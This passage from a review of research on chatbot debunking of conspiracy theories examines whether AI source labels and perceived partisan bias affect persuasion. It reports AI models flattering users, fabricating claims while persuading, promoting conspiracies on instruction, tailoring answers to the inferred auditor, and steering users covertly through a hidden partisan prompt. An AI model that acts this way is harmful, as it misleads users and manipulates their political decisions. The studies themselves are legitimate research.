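| Participant's choice, second study | February–March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,346 | 12.3* | 0.79* |
| Attempt to assassinate Donald Trump | July 2024 | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 472 | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Antisemitic | January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | 13.1 | 0.64 |
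| Killing of Charlie Kirk | September 2025 | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 1,042 | 7.5 | 0.37 |

*Effects from the 2024 manuscript, before the correction; the numbers of believers are the corrected ones.

Each participant in Rabb and colleagues' study endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Their reasons varied widely. Among supporters of the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, 60% of the claims offered as evidence were each made by only one participant, so a standard leaflet could not have answered most of them.

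A third group in the study read only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, which is close to a verdict without an argument. The dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this label did, so the label accounted for roughly 4 of the 13 points. This result fits *Just the facts*, a later experiment on why the dialogues work.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants rated their belief again. A person's rating was still down by about half a point for every point it had fallen right after the experiment, so Rabb and colleagues say that half the effect remained. But belief in the dialogue group had barely recovered. It averaged 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up. The gap between the groups narrowed largely because belief in the control group had declined in the meantime.

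The dialogue weakened belief in conspiracy theories about Jews, but average favourability towards Jews did not differ significantly between the groups. Favourability did rise by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who started out unfavourable. The dialogue weakened belief in the conspiracy theories least among the participants who were most antisemitic to begin with.

For politically contested facts, the most relevant follow-up is by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Before the 2024 election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. An AI checked each participant's own claim in conversation. Confidence in the claim fell more than after an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. A version of the AI that appealed to participants' values as well as to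 information did no better. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, perhaps partly because they started with the most confidence to lose.

### Theories that are days old

A chatbot arguing about the moon landing can draw on decades of rebuttals, but it may have nothing to draw on just after a shooting. When a gunman wounded Trump in July 2024, investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week, half of Americans in one representative survey had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it.

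Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran their first experiment 3 to 11 days after that shooting and their second 6 to 8 days after the killing of Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. Some participants had no conversation and instead read a sheet of 15 facts about the event, with citations to news outlets such as Fox News and CNN. Their belief fell by only about 1 point more than that of people who had chatted about cats and dogs, whereas the dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points. The researchers found no reliable difference in the dialogue's effect between Republicans and Democrats.

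The effect is about half as large as the one for established theories, though it is surprising that there was any. The transcripts suggest how it came about. When discussing the Trump shooting, the model devoted fewer of its sentences to facts and logic than it had with classic theories. It devoted more to how much was still unknown, which sources deserve trust, and questions such as what evidence would change the person's mind. For the Kirk killing, about which more information was public, its approach was closer to the usual one.

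Advice to wait for evidence can be a good reason to lower one's confidence. A person who is 80% sure of a plot three days after a shooting, with no evidence for it, should be less sure even if nobody can yet disprove it. Trust in the official explanation rose after the Kirk dialogues but not after the Trump ones, when there was hardly any official explanation, so the dialogues did not simply push people towards the authorities' account.

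The newness of the events also caused errors. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model firmly denied that Kirk had been murdered, probably because its training data predated the killing. Only seven of those conversations were with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and leaving them out made no real difference to the immediate results. Still, an error about something everybody agrees on makes the chatbot a poor arbiter of disputed facts.

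The spillover to other conspiracy theories that the 2024 paper reported may be real, but it looks small and unreliable. After a second gunman was found near Trump in September 2024, 270 believers answered a survey about the incident. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk study's follow-up, which was larger and preregistered, found no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

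### A fifth less belief

In the first 2024 study, the figures imply that average belief fell by 20%, from about 82 to about 65, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. This does not mean that one believer in five gave up the theory, or that the typical believer did. By Bayes' rule, someone who moves that far is treating the conversation as evidence about two and a half times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. That is more weight than Carl gave the arbiter's verdict, and far less than Ruth gave it.

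Some people moved much further than the average. In the same study, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so the eight-minute conversation led roughly one believer in four to doubt the theory. "It's not a miracle cure," Costello told Axios in *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

All of this evidence is self-reported, and some participants may have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted. Rabb and colleagues reply that people who read only the warning label could tell as well, and their ratings changed much less. This argument is good but incomplete, because it is harder to hold out against someone who has argued politely with you for several minutes than against one sentence on a screen. The follow-ups are a stronger reply, since few people would remember after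 two months which answer the researchers wanted. There is little evidence about behaviour. Participants in the second 2024 study said they would be more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory, but nobody checked whether they did.

A bigger doubt is who would have such a conversation at all. The researchers paid the volunteers to finish. Even so, 32 people in the Trump study quit during the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 during the unrelated one. The main effect remained when the researchers assumed that those who quit had not changed their minds. On the DebunkBot website, where nobody gets paid, most of the more than 30,000 visitors left without completing a conversation.

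Among the visitors who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain, according to Dollman. There was no control group to show how many of these changes would have happened anyway. Most of the visitors were highly educated Democrats. The site also invited them to test their beliefs against an AI, which some may have taken as a contest. The results are weak evidence about committed believers, who have the least reason to visit a site with that name.

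### A persuader is not yet a judge

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that the participant was wrong and had the model argue against the participant's belief. An arbiter, by contrast, has to work out which side is right. The difference hardly matters for the moon landing, but it matters for Dollman's theory, because US intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory. DebunkBot's instructions still called his belief "epistemically fraught" and told the model to talk him out of it. If his confidence had fallen from 80 to 60, the experiment would have counted that as a success, whether or not the evidence justified the drop.

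Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory could also substantially increase belief in it.

People who ask an ordinary chatbot about a stolen election get a model with neither instruction. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand said that commercial chatbots give mostly pretty good information but also aim to give answers the user will like. He thought it was unclear how much such a chatbot would correct or flatter a believer.

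## Do people change their minds because it is an AI, or because of the arguments?

The experiments by Costello and colleagues left open whether belief in conspiracy theories fell because people trusted the AI or because its evidence was good. If trust was the reason, the effect would fade once people decided that the AI was biased, whereas if the evidence was the reason, a well-informed person could have had the same effect. To find out which, researchers have attributed the same arguments to a different source, or kept the AI but removed its arguments.

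### The same chatbot under another name

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an "expert". Everyone was actually chatting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. It had instructions to argue against a belief the participant had just described. Of the 955 participants, 506 had described a conspiracy theory and 449 some other claim that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the model wrote in a more human, conversational style.

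After two rounds, confidence had fallen by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the name of the source nor the style made a significant difference. No comparison group chatted about something else, so part of the fall might have happened without any debunking, but that part should be the same under both source names.

A label can also make no difference because people don't believe it, and "expert" doesn't necessarily mean "human". In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group wrote as if their partner had been a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people quit in the expert group (47.5%) than in the AI group (42.7%), which could have distorted the comparison if the most stubborn people were the ones who left. The result also held when the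 researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their mind.

Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model that ignores the label and the style by about 518,000 to 1 over a model with six extra terms, which covered the label, the style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If all six terms contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 9. This is decent evidence against a label effect, but far weaker than a factor of 518,000.

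The wording of the conversations varied because the model was responding to what people wrote, and people who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary. A more serious limitation is that the AI label was compared with an expert label. Many people trust experts, so equal results could mean that neither label mattered or that both mattered equally.

### A stranger, an expert and a trainee

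For *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel of the University of Toronto and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Each had a conversation of up to five rounds with ChatGPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that their partner was ChatGPT, some that it was an expert on the topic, and some that it was a source with no authority, another survey respondent who disagreed with them.

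Certainty fell in all three groups, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate version of the claim. The ChatGPT label was no more persuasive than the fellow respondent label, but the expert label was more persuasive. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), an account of the study for general readers, describes a participant who had believed there was widespread fraud in the 2020 election and afterwards chose the statement that there had been none. The conversations failed to change two beliefs common among Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

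The researchers also measured how objective and knowledgeable people thought ChatGPT was. If the machine heuristic explained why ChatGPT was persuasive, people who rated it highly should have changed their minds more when they knew they were talking to it. The study found no such pattern. In the original conspiracy experiment, people who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but they may also have had other traits that made them easier to persuade.

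The fellow respondent is a better test of deference than the expert, because few people would accept a random stranger as the arbiter of an election dispute. But the test depends on participants believing that a stranger wrote the replies. In a separate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who debated GPT-4 without being told what it was correctly identified it as an AI about three times in four. If many of Goel's participants also guessed, the study was partly comparing ChatGPT with itself. Debaters who thought they faced an AI also had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position, but this is only a correlation. Some may have decided that their opponent was an AI because they had come to agree with it.

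Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, worked harder to make the supposed human partner believable. Their 554 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, were critical of the COVID-19 vaccine and endorsed a conspiracy theory. One group knew it was debating an AI, while another was told its partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The researchers invented a background story for the partner, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours. Both groups were actually talking to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model since superseded.

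Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had predicted. It rose by less than a point in a group that talked about the fire department. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. In a statistical analysis, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the roughly 6 points between the labels. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

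The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of the original group, and made no similar exclusion from the AI group. People who doubted the false label may also have been harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the average fall under the human label from 13 points to about 9. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could account for much of the difference.

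Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why they found an effect when Boissin and colleagues did not. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and public opinion of chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. Expertise can't be the reason, since a communication student is not an expert on vaccines.

### Taking away the evidence

In *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original conspiracy study, 1,297 participants discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the debunking conversation. Several versions tested whether something other than evidence changed people's minds.

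- In one, participants knew from the start that the AI was trying to change their minds. The effect survived, so it did not depend on people thinking that the AI had no agenda.
- In another, they had to debate the AI. Treating the conversation as a contest did not remove the effect either.
- Another version had the AI supply facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief still fell.
- Another kept the AI's explanations concise, and this too left the effect in place, so sheer volume of text was not essential.
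- In the version most relevant to deference, the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. This had no detectable effect.

*Just the facts* reports that only that last version undermined the effect. If people tended to accept conclusions because an AI endorsed them, an AI that openly urged them to drop a belief should have had some influence even without evidence. But each of the eight versions had only about 160 people, assuming equal groups, so the study could have missed a fall of two or three points. An AI that never mentions a fact may also seem evasive, which could cancel out some of people's initial trust in it.

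Analysis of the conversations led to the same conclusion. Only tactics based on reasoning helped explain the fall in belief, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence. These self-reports are weak evidence, because it is more flattering to say one followed the facts than to say one gave in to a machine. The effect was also larger among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for and consider evidence against one's views, which deference alone would not obviously explain. Larger studies of political persuasion likewise point to the supply of factual claims, some of them fabricated, as Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

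A chatbot can also weaken a belief by asking questions, without supplying any evidence. Marco Meyer and colleagues tested one in a 2024 study in the HKS Misinformation Review. It asked believers in conspiracy theories to examine their reasons and how sure they could be of them. Someone who says a photograph proves a plot, for instance, might realise when asked that they don't know who took it. Conviction weakened, but it also weakened among people who did a reflection exercise without a chatbot. A questioner offers no verdict to accept, so deference can hardly explain the change. The version of GPT-4 that failed may therefore have done so because it gave people no reason to think again, which either evidence or a well-chosen question can provide.

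### Getting a hearing for the other side

The AI label does better when researchers measure people's willingness to listen. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,116 people read an argument against their own position on a divisive issue. Only the argument's stated author varied.

In one study, participants thought a text on universal healthcare was written by either ChatGPT or an expert. They rated ChatGPT as less biased than the expert (4.21 vs. 5.06), more informative (6.35 vs. 5.82) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 vs. 6.54). In another, people were more receptive to an argument about vaccination when they thought it came from Google's chatbot Bard rather than a social media influencer, and more willing to share it and look for more information. In a third, on gun control, people felt slightly warmer towards the other side when a message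 was attributed to an AI model rather than an advocacy group.

Tormala's explanation, in Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, is that people assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and out to win, so they stop listening. That fits the machine heuristic well. But an AI can easily seem more neutral than influencers and advocacy groups, since persuading people is much of what those groups and influencers do. The reported results of the study with an expert cover what people thought of the source, but not whether anyone believed its argument. Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary.

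The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people often find a text less persuasive when it is attributed to an AI than when the same text is attributed to a person. It describes one experiment in which people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know which of the two the advice came from.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether a message persuaded people, rather than whether they were open to it. In 2024, 1,601 Americans were given an AI-written message about a policy on which few people hold firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Almost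 everyone who saw a label believed it.

The messages moved support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the effect by up to 1.7 points or increased it by up to 2.0. Compared with the human label, it could have reduced the effect by up to 2.9 points or increased it by up to 0.8. The AI label may therefore have had a small effect, but it can't explain most of the change in support. The labels' effect did not differ by party, but messages with the AI label moved older participants less than messages with the human label did.

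These were policy questions with no strong party divide, so the result may not carry over to a claim that an election was stolen. Both labels also included the word "expert". Reactions to fact-checks from Grok split along party lines, but reactions to those from Perplexity did not, which suggests that a generic AI label may hide reactions to particular products.

### Who prefers an AI fact-check?

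Experiments with fact-checking labels seem to disagree about whether AI works better than human fact-checkers on conservatives. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes research by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and put more weight on the news source's reputation. By contrast, Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, funded by an LSE research centre, found that AI labels worked better on Republicans than fact-checkers' labels did.

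| | University of Colorado Boulder | Hegemann |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 370 social media users, progressive and conservative | 1,450 Republicans |
| Country | United States and United Kingdom | United States |
| Date | 2020 and 2022 news cycles | September 2025 |
| Posts | News on climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes | Posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump |
| Stated source of the check | AI or human fact-checker | AI, fact-checkers or other users |
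| Main outcome | How believable the post seemed | Whether people reacted, commented or shared |

Much of the contradiction is only apparent, because Hegemann's study included no Democrats. It shows which label works best on Republicans, but it cannot show that AI labels work better on Republicans than on Democrats. Both findings would be correct if an AI label had a small advantage among Republicans and a large one among Democrats.

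The studies still disagree about whether conservatives respond more to AI than to human fact-checkers, but Hegemann's effect is tiny. Without a label, people engaged with 57.5% of the false posts. Fact-checker labels cut that by about 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and AI labels cut it by 2.3 points. A study of 370 people, only some of them conservative, would have little chance of detecting a difference that small.

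The source that AI is compared with probably matters too. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Labels from other users cut engagement by 2.1 points, nearly as much as the AI labels, although their lead over fact-checkers was less robust. Since those users are people, the results suggest that Republicans were reacting against fact-checkers more than they were drawn to AI. Hegemann's related explanation is that Republicans see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment didn't test this.

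The studies' dates could also explain some of the difference. AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts in a 2020 experiment, when most people had never used a chatbot. The studies also measured different outcomes. A Republican may stop believing a claim by Trump but still "like" the post out of loyalty, or believe it but not share it because a warning makes sharing embarrassing. Because the studies differ in so many ways, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

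Two further sets of experiments give some support to the idea that people see AI as a less partisan source. The University of Florida's *Don’t Believe Everything You Read Online* describes an experiment by Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor. Participants read a false post attacking one of the two main US parties over climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19, and then a correction from either scientists or an AI. When the correction came from the AI, their ratings of its credibility depended less on which party the post had attacked. This is close to what an arbiter needs, but the ratings measured how credible the correction seemed, and according to the summary, such corrections may not directly change minds.

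In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks improved discernment even when readers knew AI had been involved. According to Ballot and colleagues, strongly partisan Republicans in those experiments also thought fact-checks from AI were less biased than those from people.

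The overall results might be so inconsistent because the same reader can react to AI in opposite ways. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, compared human and AI fact-checkers that cited evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation. According to Penn State, participants thought that AI was objective and accurate but distrusted it for lacking human judgment, and the two reactions offset each other. A small change in the topic or the wording could then make either reaction the stronger one. For example, a reader might welcome an AI's check of an unemployment figure but resent its ruling on whether a politician's remark was taken out of context.

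### How much of the change is deference?

Very little of the measured change seems to come from special trust in AI. Naming AI as the source made no detectable difference in two of the conversation and message experiments, worked less well than naming an expert in Goel's, and may have reduced the effect in the study by Ballot and colleagues. In these experiments, people deferred most clearly to human experts, since ChatGPT's arguments had more effect when they were simply attributed to experts.

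But comparing two names for the source cannot detect trust that people place equally in both. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and a source then argues against it. The arguments she can assess for herself are twice as likely to come up if the claim is false as if it is true. Her trust in the source doubles that ratio, whether she thinks the source is an AI or an expert. By the rule used for Ruth and Carl, her belief falls to 37%. If she had not trusted the source at all, the same arguments would have lowered her belief only to 54%. Trust therefore accounts for about half of the fall, but an experiment comparing the AI with the expert would find no difference.

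In the comparison with a fellow respondent, if participants believed the label, any trust they had in ChatGPT had no more effect than the trust they would give a stranger. GPT-4 failed when it gave no evidence, which suggests that its opinion alone had little influence. A verdict alone can still have some effect, as the warning label did in the study by Rabb and colleagues, although the stated source of that label was not an AI.

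A better test would vary trust in the source widely while keeping the arguments fixed. Warnings about bias come closer to this than changing the source's name does, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that such warnings made ChatGPT seem less persuasive. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that her own null result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

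Even participants persuaded entirely by evidence usually take it on trust, as Carl would have if he had not looked up the vote totals. This isn't necessarily deference in the strict sense, since it is often reasonable to accept a specific, checkable statement from a source with no obvious reason to lie. But it means they can be misled if the statement is false. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading AI-written article influenced readers whether they thought its author was an AI or a human. Warning them in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce that article's influence.

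## What happens when people think the AI takes sides?

The labels in those experiments named an AI, an expert or a stranger, with no mention of politics. Someone who suspects that a chatbot favours the other party has a more specific reason to discount it, the same one Carl had. It might reject their side's claims whether or not they are true. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a June survey of 2,585 people, 57% of US voters said they trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to give accurate and unbiased information. The question combined accuracy with bias, though, so the result doesn't show how many people suspect bias, or in whose favour.

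### Which way chatbots seem to lean

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare them without knowing which model had written which. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

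Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which they rated close to neutral on average. xAI's models came second, which is surprising given Musk's politics. But participants didn't know when they were reading Grok, so they were judging only its answers. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, participants did know, and their reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party. A chatbot's reputation can evidently differ from the impression its answers make.

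A newer study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), finds a similar lean, except in Grok. In the study, 7,434 Americans gave their own position on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated answers from unnamed models. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 on the conservative side. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick had smaller gaps in the same direction. Grok 4.1 had almost no gap (0.61 and 0.60) because liberals liked it less than the other models; conservatives didn't like it more. Approval isn't quite the same as perceived neutrality, since a liberal may approve of an answer simply because she agrees with it.

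These perceptions probably have some basis. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT frequently gave left-leaning arguments while Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides. But a model's actual lean is hard to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that the standard questionnaires partly measure how models adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking.

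The larger limitation is that both user studies mostly concerned values. For example, Westwood and colleagues asked whether to abolish the death penalty, and a model from Alibaba replied that abolition would promote fairness. People can see that answer as left-wing without thinking that the same model would misreport a vote count. Some may still distrust the model on facts because its values seem left-wing. Hall told Harrison that even a purely factual answer might seem biased, which he and his colleagues planned to test.

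### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

Most unwarned participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the researchers could instill one in randomly chosen participants and measure how it affected persuasion.

Of the 2,414 people they first recruited, 93% held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

- the government should cut spending in hard times, as a household would;
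- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing;
- every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen;
- trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs;
- tax cuts pay for themselves;
- buying American-made goods makes the country wealthier.

DiGiuseppe and Robison chose the six claims so that they would not all favor one party. Some claims mix fact with judgment. The one about trade deficits, for example, uses the word "bad", so part of what ChatGPT changed may have been opinion.

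Before the three-round conversation, each participant saw one of four screens.

- The control screen was blank.
- The undirected warning said that AI systems can have biases, that their makers try to reduce them, and that the answers were not the final word on contested issues.
- The light warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read that it leaned left, and Democrats that it leaned right.
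- The strong warning added material about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, next to a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, next to a photograph of him with Trump.

The facts about Altman were all true, which shows how easily a critic can make the same company look hostile to either party. In all four groups, the model had the same instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as possible without making up evidence. The instructions also included trying to seem human, even though participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

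Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on the 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%) and the light one by 23% (9% to 35%). The difference between them could be due to chance, so the material about Altman may have added nothing. The undirected warning had no detectable effect. Participants seem to have cared more that an AI might be biased against them than that it might be biased in general.

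The warnings also prevented some complete reversals, in which people went from at least moderate agreement to none at all or switched to the economists' statement. In the control group, 34.4% of people reversed, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The strong warning prevented about 12 reversals per 100 people, more than a third of those that would otherwise have happened.

The 28% figure could be too low. If 0.20 points of the fall in each group would have happened without any conversation, the conversation's own effect would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.66, a loss of 34%. The figure could also be too high, because participants who see a warning just before a conversation may infer that the researchers expect them to resist.

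The effect of the warnings was slightly larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference was not significant. It also did not clearly depend on how partisan people were, how much they disliked the other party, how much they already trusted AI, or how much they said they knew about the topic.

This experiment provides some of the evidence that comparisons between an "AI" and an "expert" label could not. At least a quarter of ChatGPT's persuasive effect seems to have depended on people not thinking that it was against them, but most of the effect remained when they were told that it was. Trust may still explain some of the remaining effect. The strong warning lowered participants' general trust in AI chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so few of them can have concluded that ChatGPT was worthless as a source.

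### Warned people argued back

The warnings might have worked by leading people to stop making an effort, dismiss the evidence, or argue against it. To find out, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model, GPT-5 mini, read pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative. It compared each conversation with about 30 others. A statistical model then turned the results into a score for each person, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. The researchers repeated the procedure for dismissiveness and measured effort by counting the words people wrote.

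People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they were more dismissive or had disengaged.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, in which party loyalty leads people to look for ways to reject unwelcome evidence, but it also fits reasonable caution. Suppose a Republican who has just read that ChatGPT leans left asks it which tax cuts failed to pay for themselves, and whether it has left out any that succeeded. She may be defending her side, or she may be sensibly checking a source that might be selective. A careful sceptic should resist bad arguments more than good ones, while a loyal partisan should resist both if they are unwelcome. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the model had the same instructions to make a truthful case in every conversation.

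People who argue back stay in the conversation, where a chatbot can answer their objections. Outside an experiment, though, people who think the AI is biased might never start one. Participants who had read the strong warning were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by a fifth of a standard deviation) and found ChatGPT's arguments less persuasive (by almost a third of a standard deviation). People may also rely less on AI when nobody has accused it of party bias. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant when researchers described it as having particular values.

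### Fact-checking with a left-wing or right-wing chatbot

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed only what people thought of a chatbot, whereas He and colleagues changed the chatbot itself. They gave one version of GPT-5.1 a left-leaning persona and limited its searches mainly to left-leaning news sites, and gave another version a right-leaning persona and mainly right-leaning sites. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot would use, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and coloured labels marked each citation as left or right. Although participants weren't told that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, most recognised which way each one leaned.

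In the first experiment, 412 US adults rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a 5-point scale. They then checked four with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. Every answer began with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable", followed by reasons and citations. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

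| Headline | Verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot was on the other political side from the participant. Wrong verdicts had the opposite effect, and wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it as much as correctly calling it true raised trust. Trust usually fell even when the chatbot declined to give a verdict, although the size of the drop varied and it wasn't always statistically significant. No comparison group rated the headlines a second time without a chatbot, so some of these changes may have other causes. But drift alone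 would not have made trust rise and fall with the verdicts.

A chatbot's apparent politics mattered in one situation. In the first experiment, when a true headline favoured the party people opposed, their trust in the headline rose less if the chatbot confirming it also seemed to favour that party than if it seemed moderate. A Republican, for example, would expect a left-wing chatbot to confirm a headline that flatters Democrats whether or not it is true.

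In a study by He and colleagues, a chatbot's perceived politics made no difference to how far trust in false headlines fell. This held even where readers had reason to suspect bias, such as when a left-wing chatbot rejected a headline flattering Republicans. Perhaps people need less convincing to doubt a headline than to believe it.

These chatbots were partisan in tone and sources more than in their conclusions. The researchers required both to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check when they could. The left-leaning one gave the correct verdict on 88% to 91% of headlines, depending on the experiment and whether the headline was true, and the right-leaning one on 80% to 91%. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot that routinely slants its verdicts to favor its side.

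### A slant that nobody announced

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a side and did not tell participants about the slant. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. They produced the slant by adding hidden text to every message a participant sent. Petrova (2025) quotes one example in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*: "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat."

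In one task, people gave their opinion on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage, and then asked the chatbot about them. Four in five began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more favourable than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal version became less favourable. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version lowered support in both parties, but the liberal version didn't raise it more than the neutral version did. The neutral version, which served as the control, had already moved both parties to the left on those topics.

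In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their budget after getting the chatbot's advice. On average, Democrats advised by the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans advised by the liberal version cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points.

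The slanted versions used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative version focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version on fairness and vulnerable people. This kind of slant is hard to catch by checking facts, because each statement could be true.

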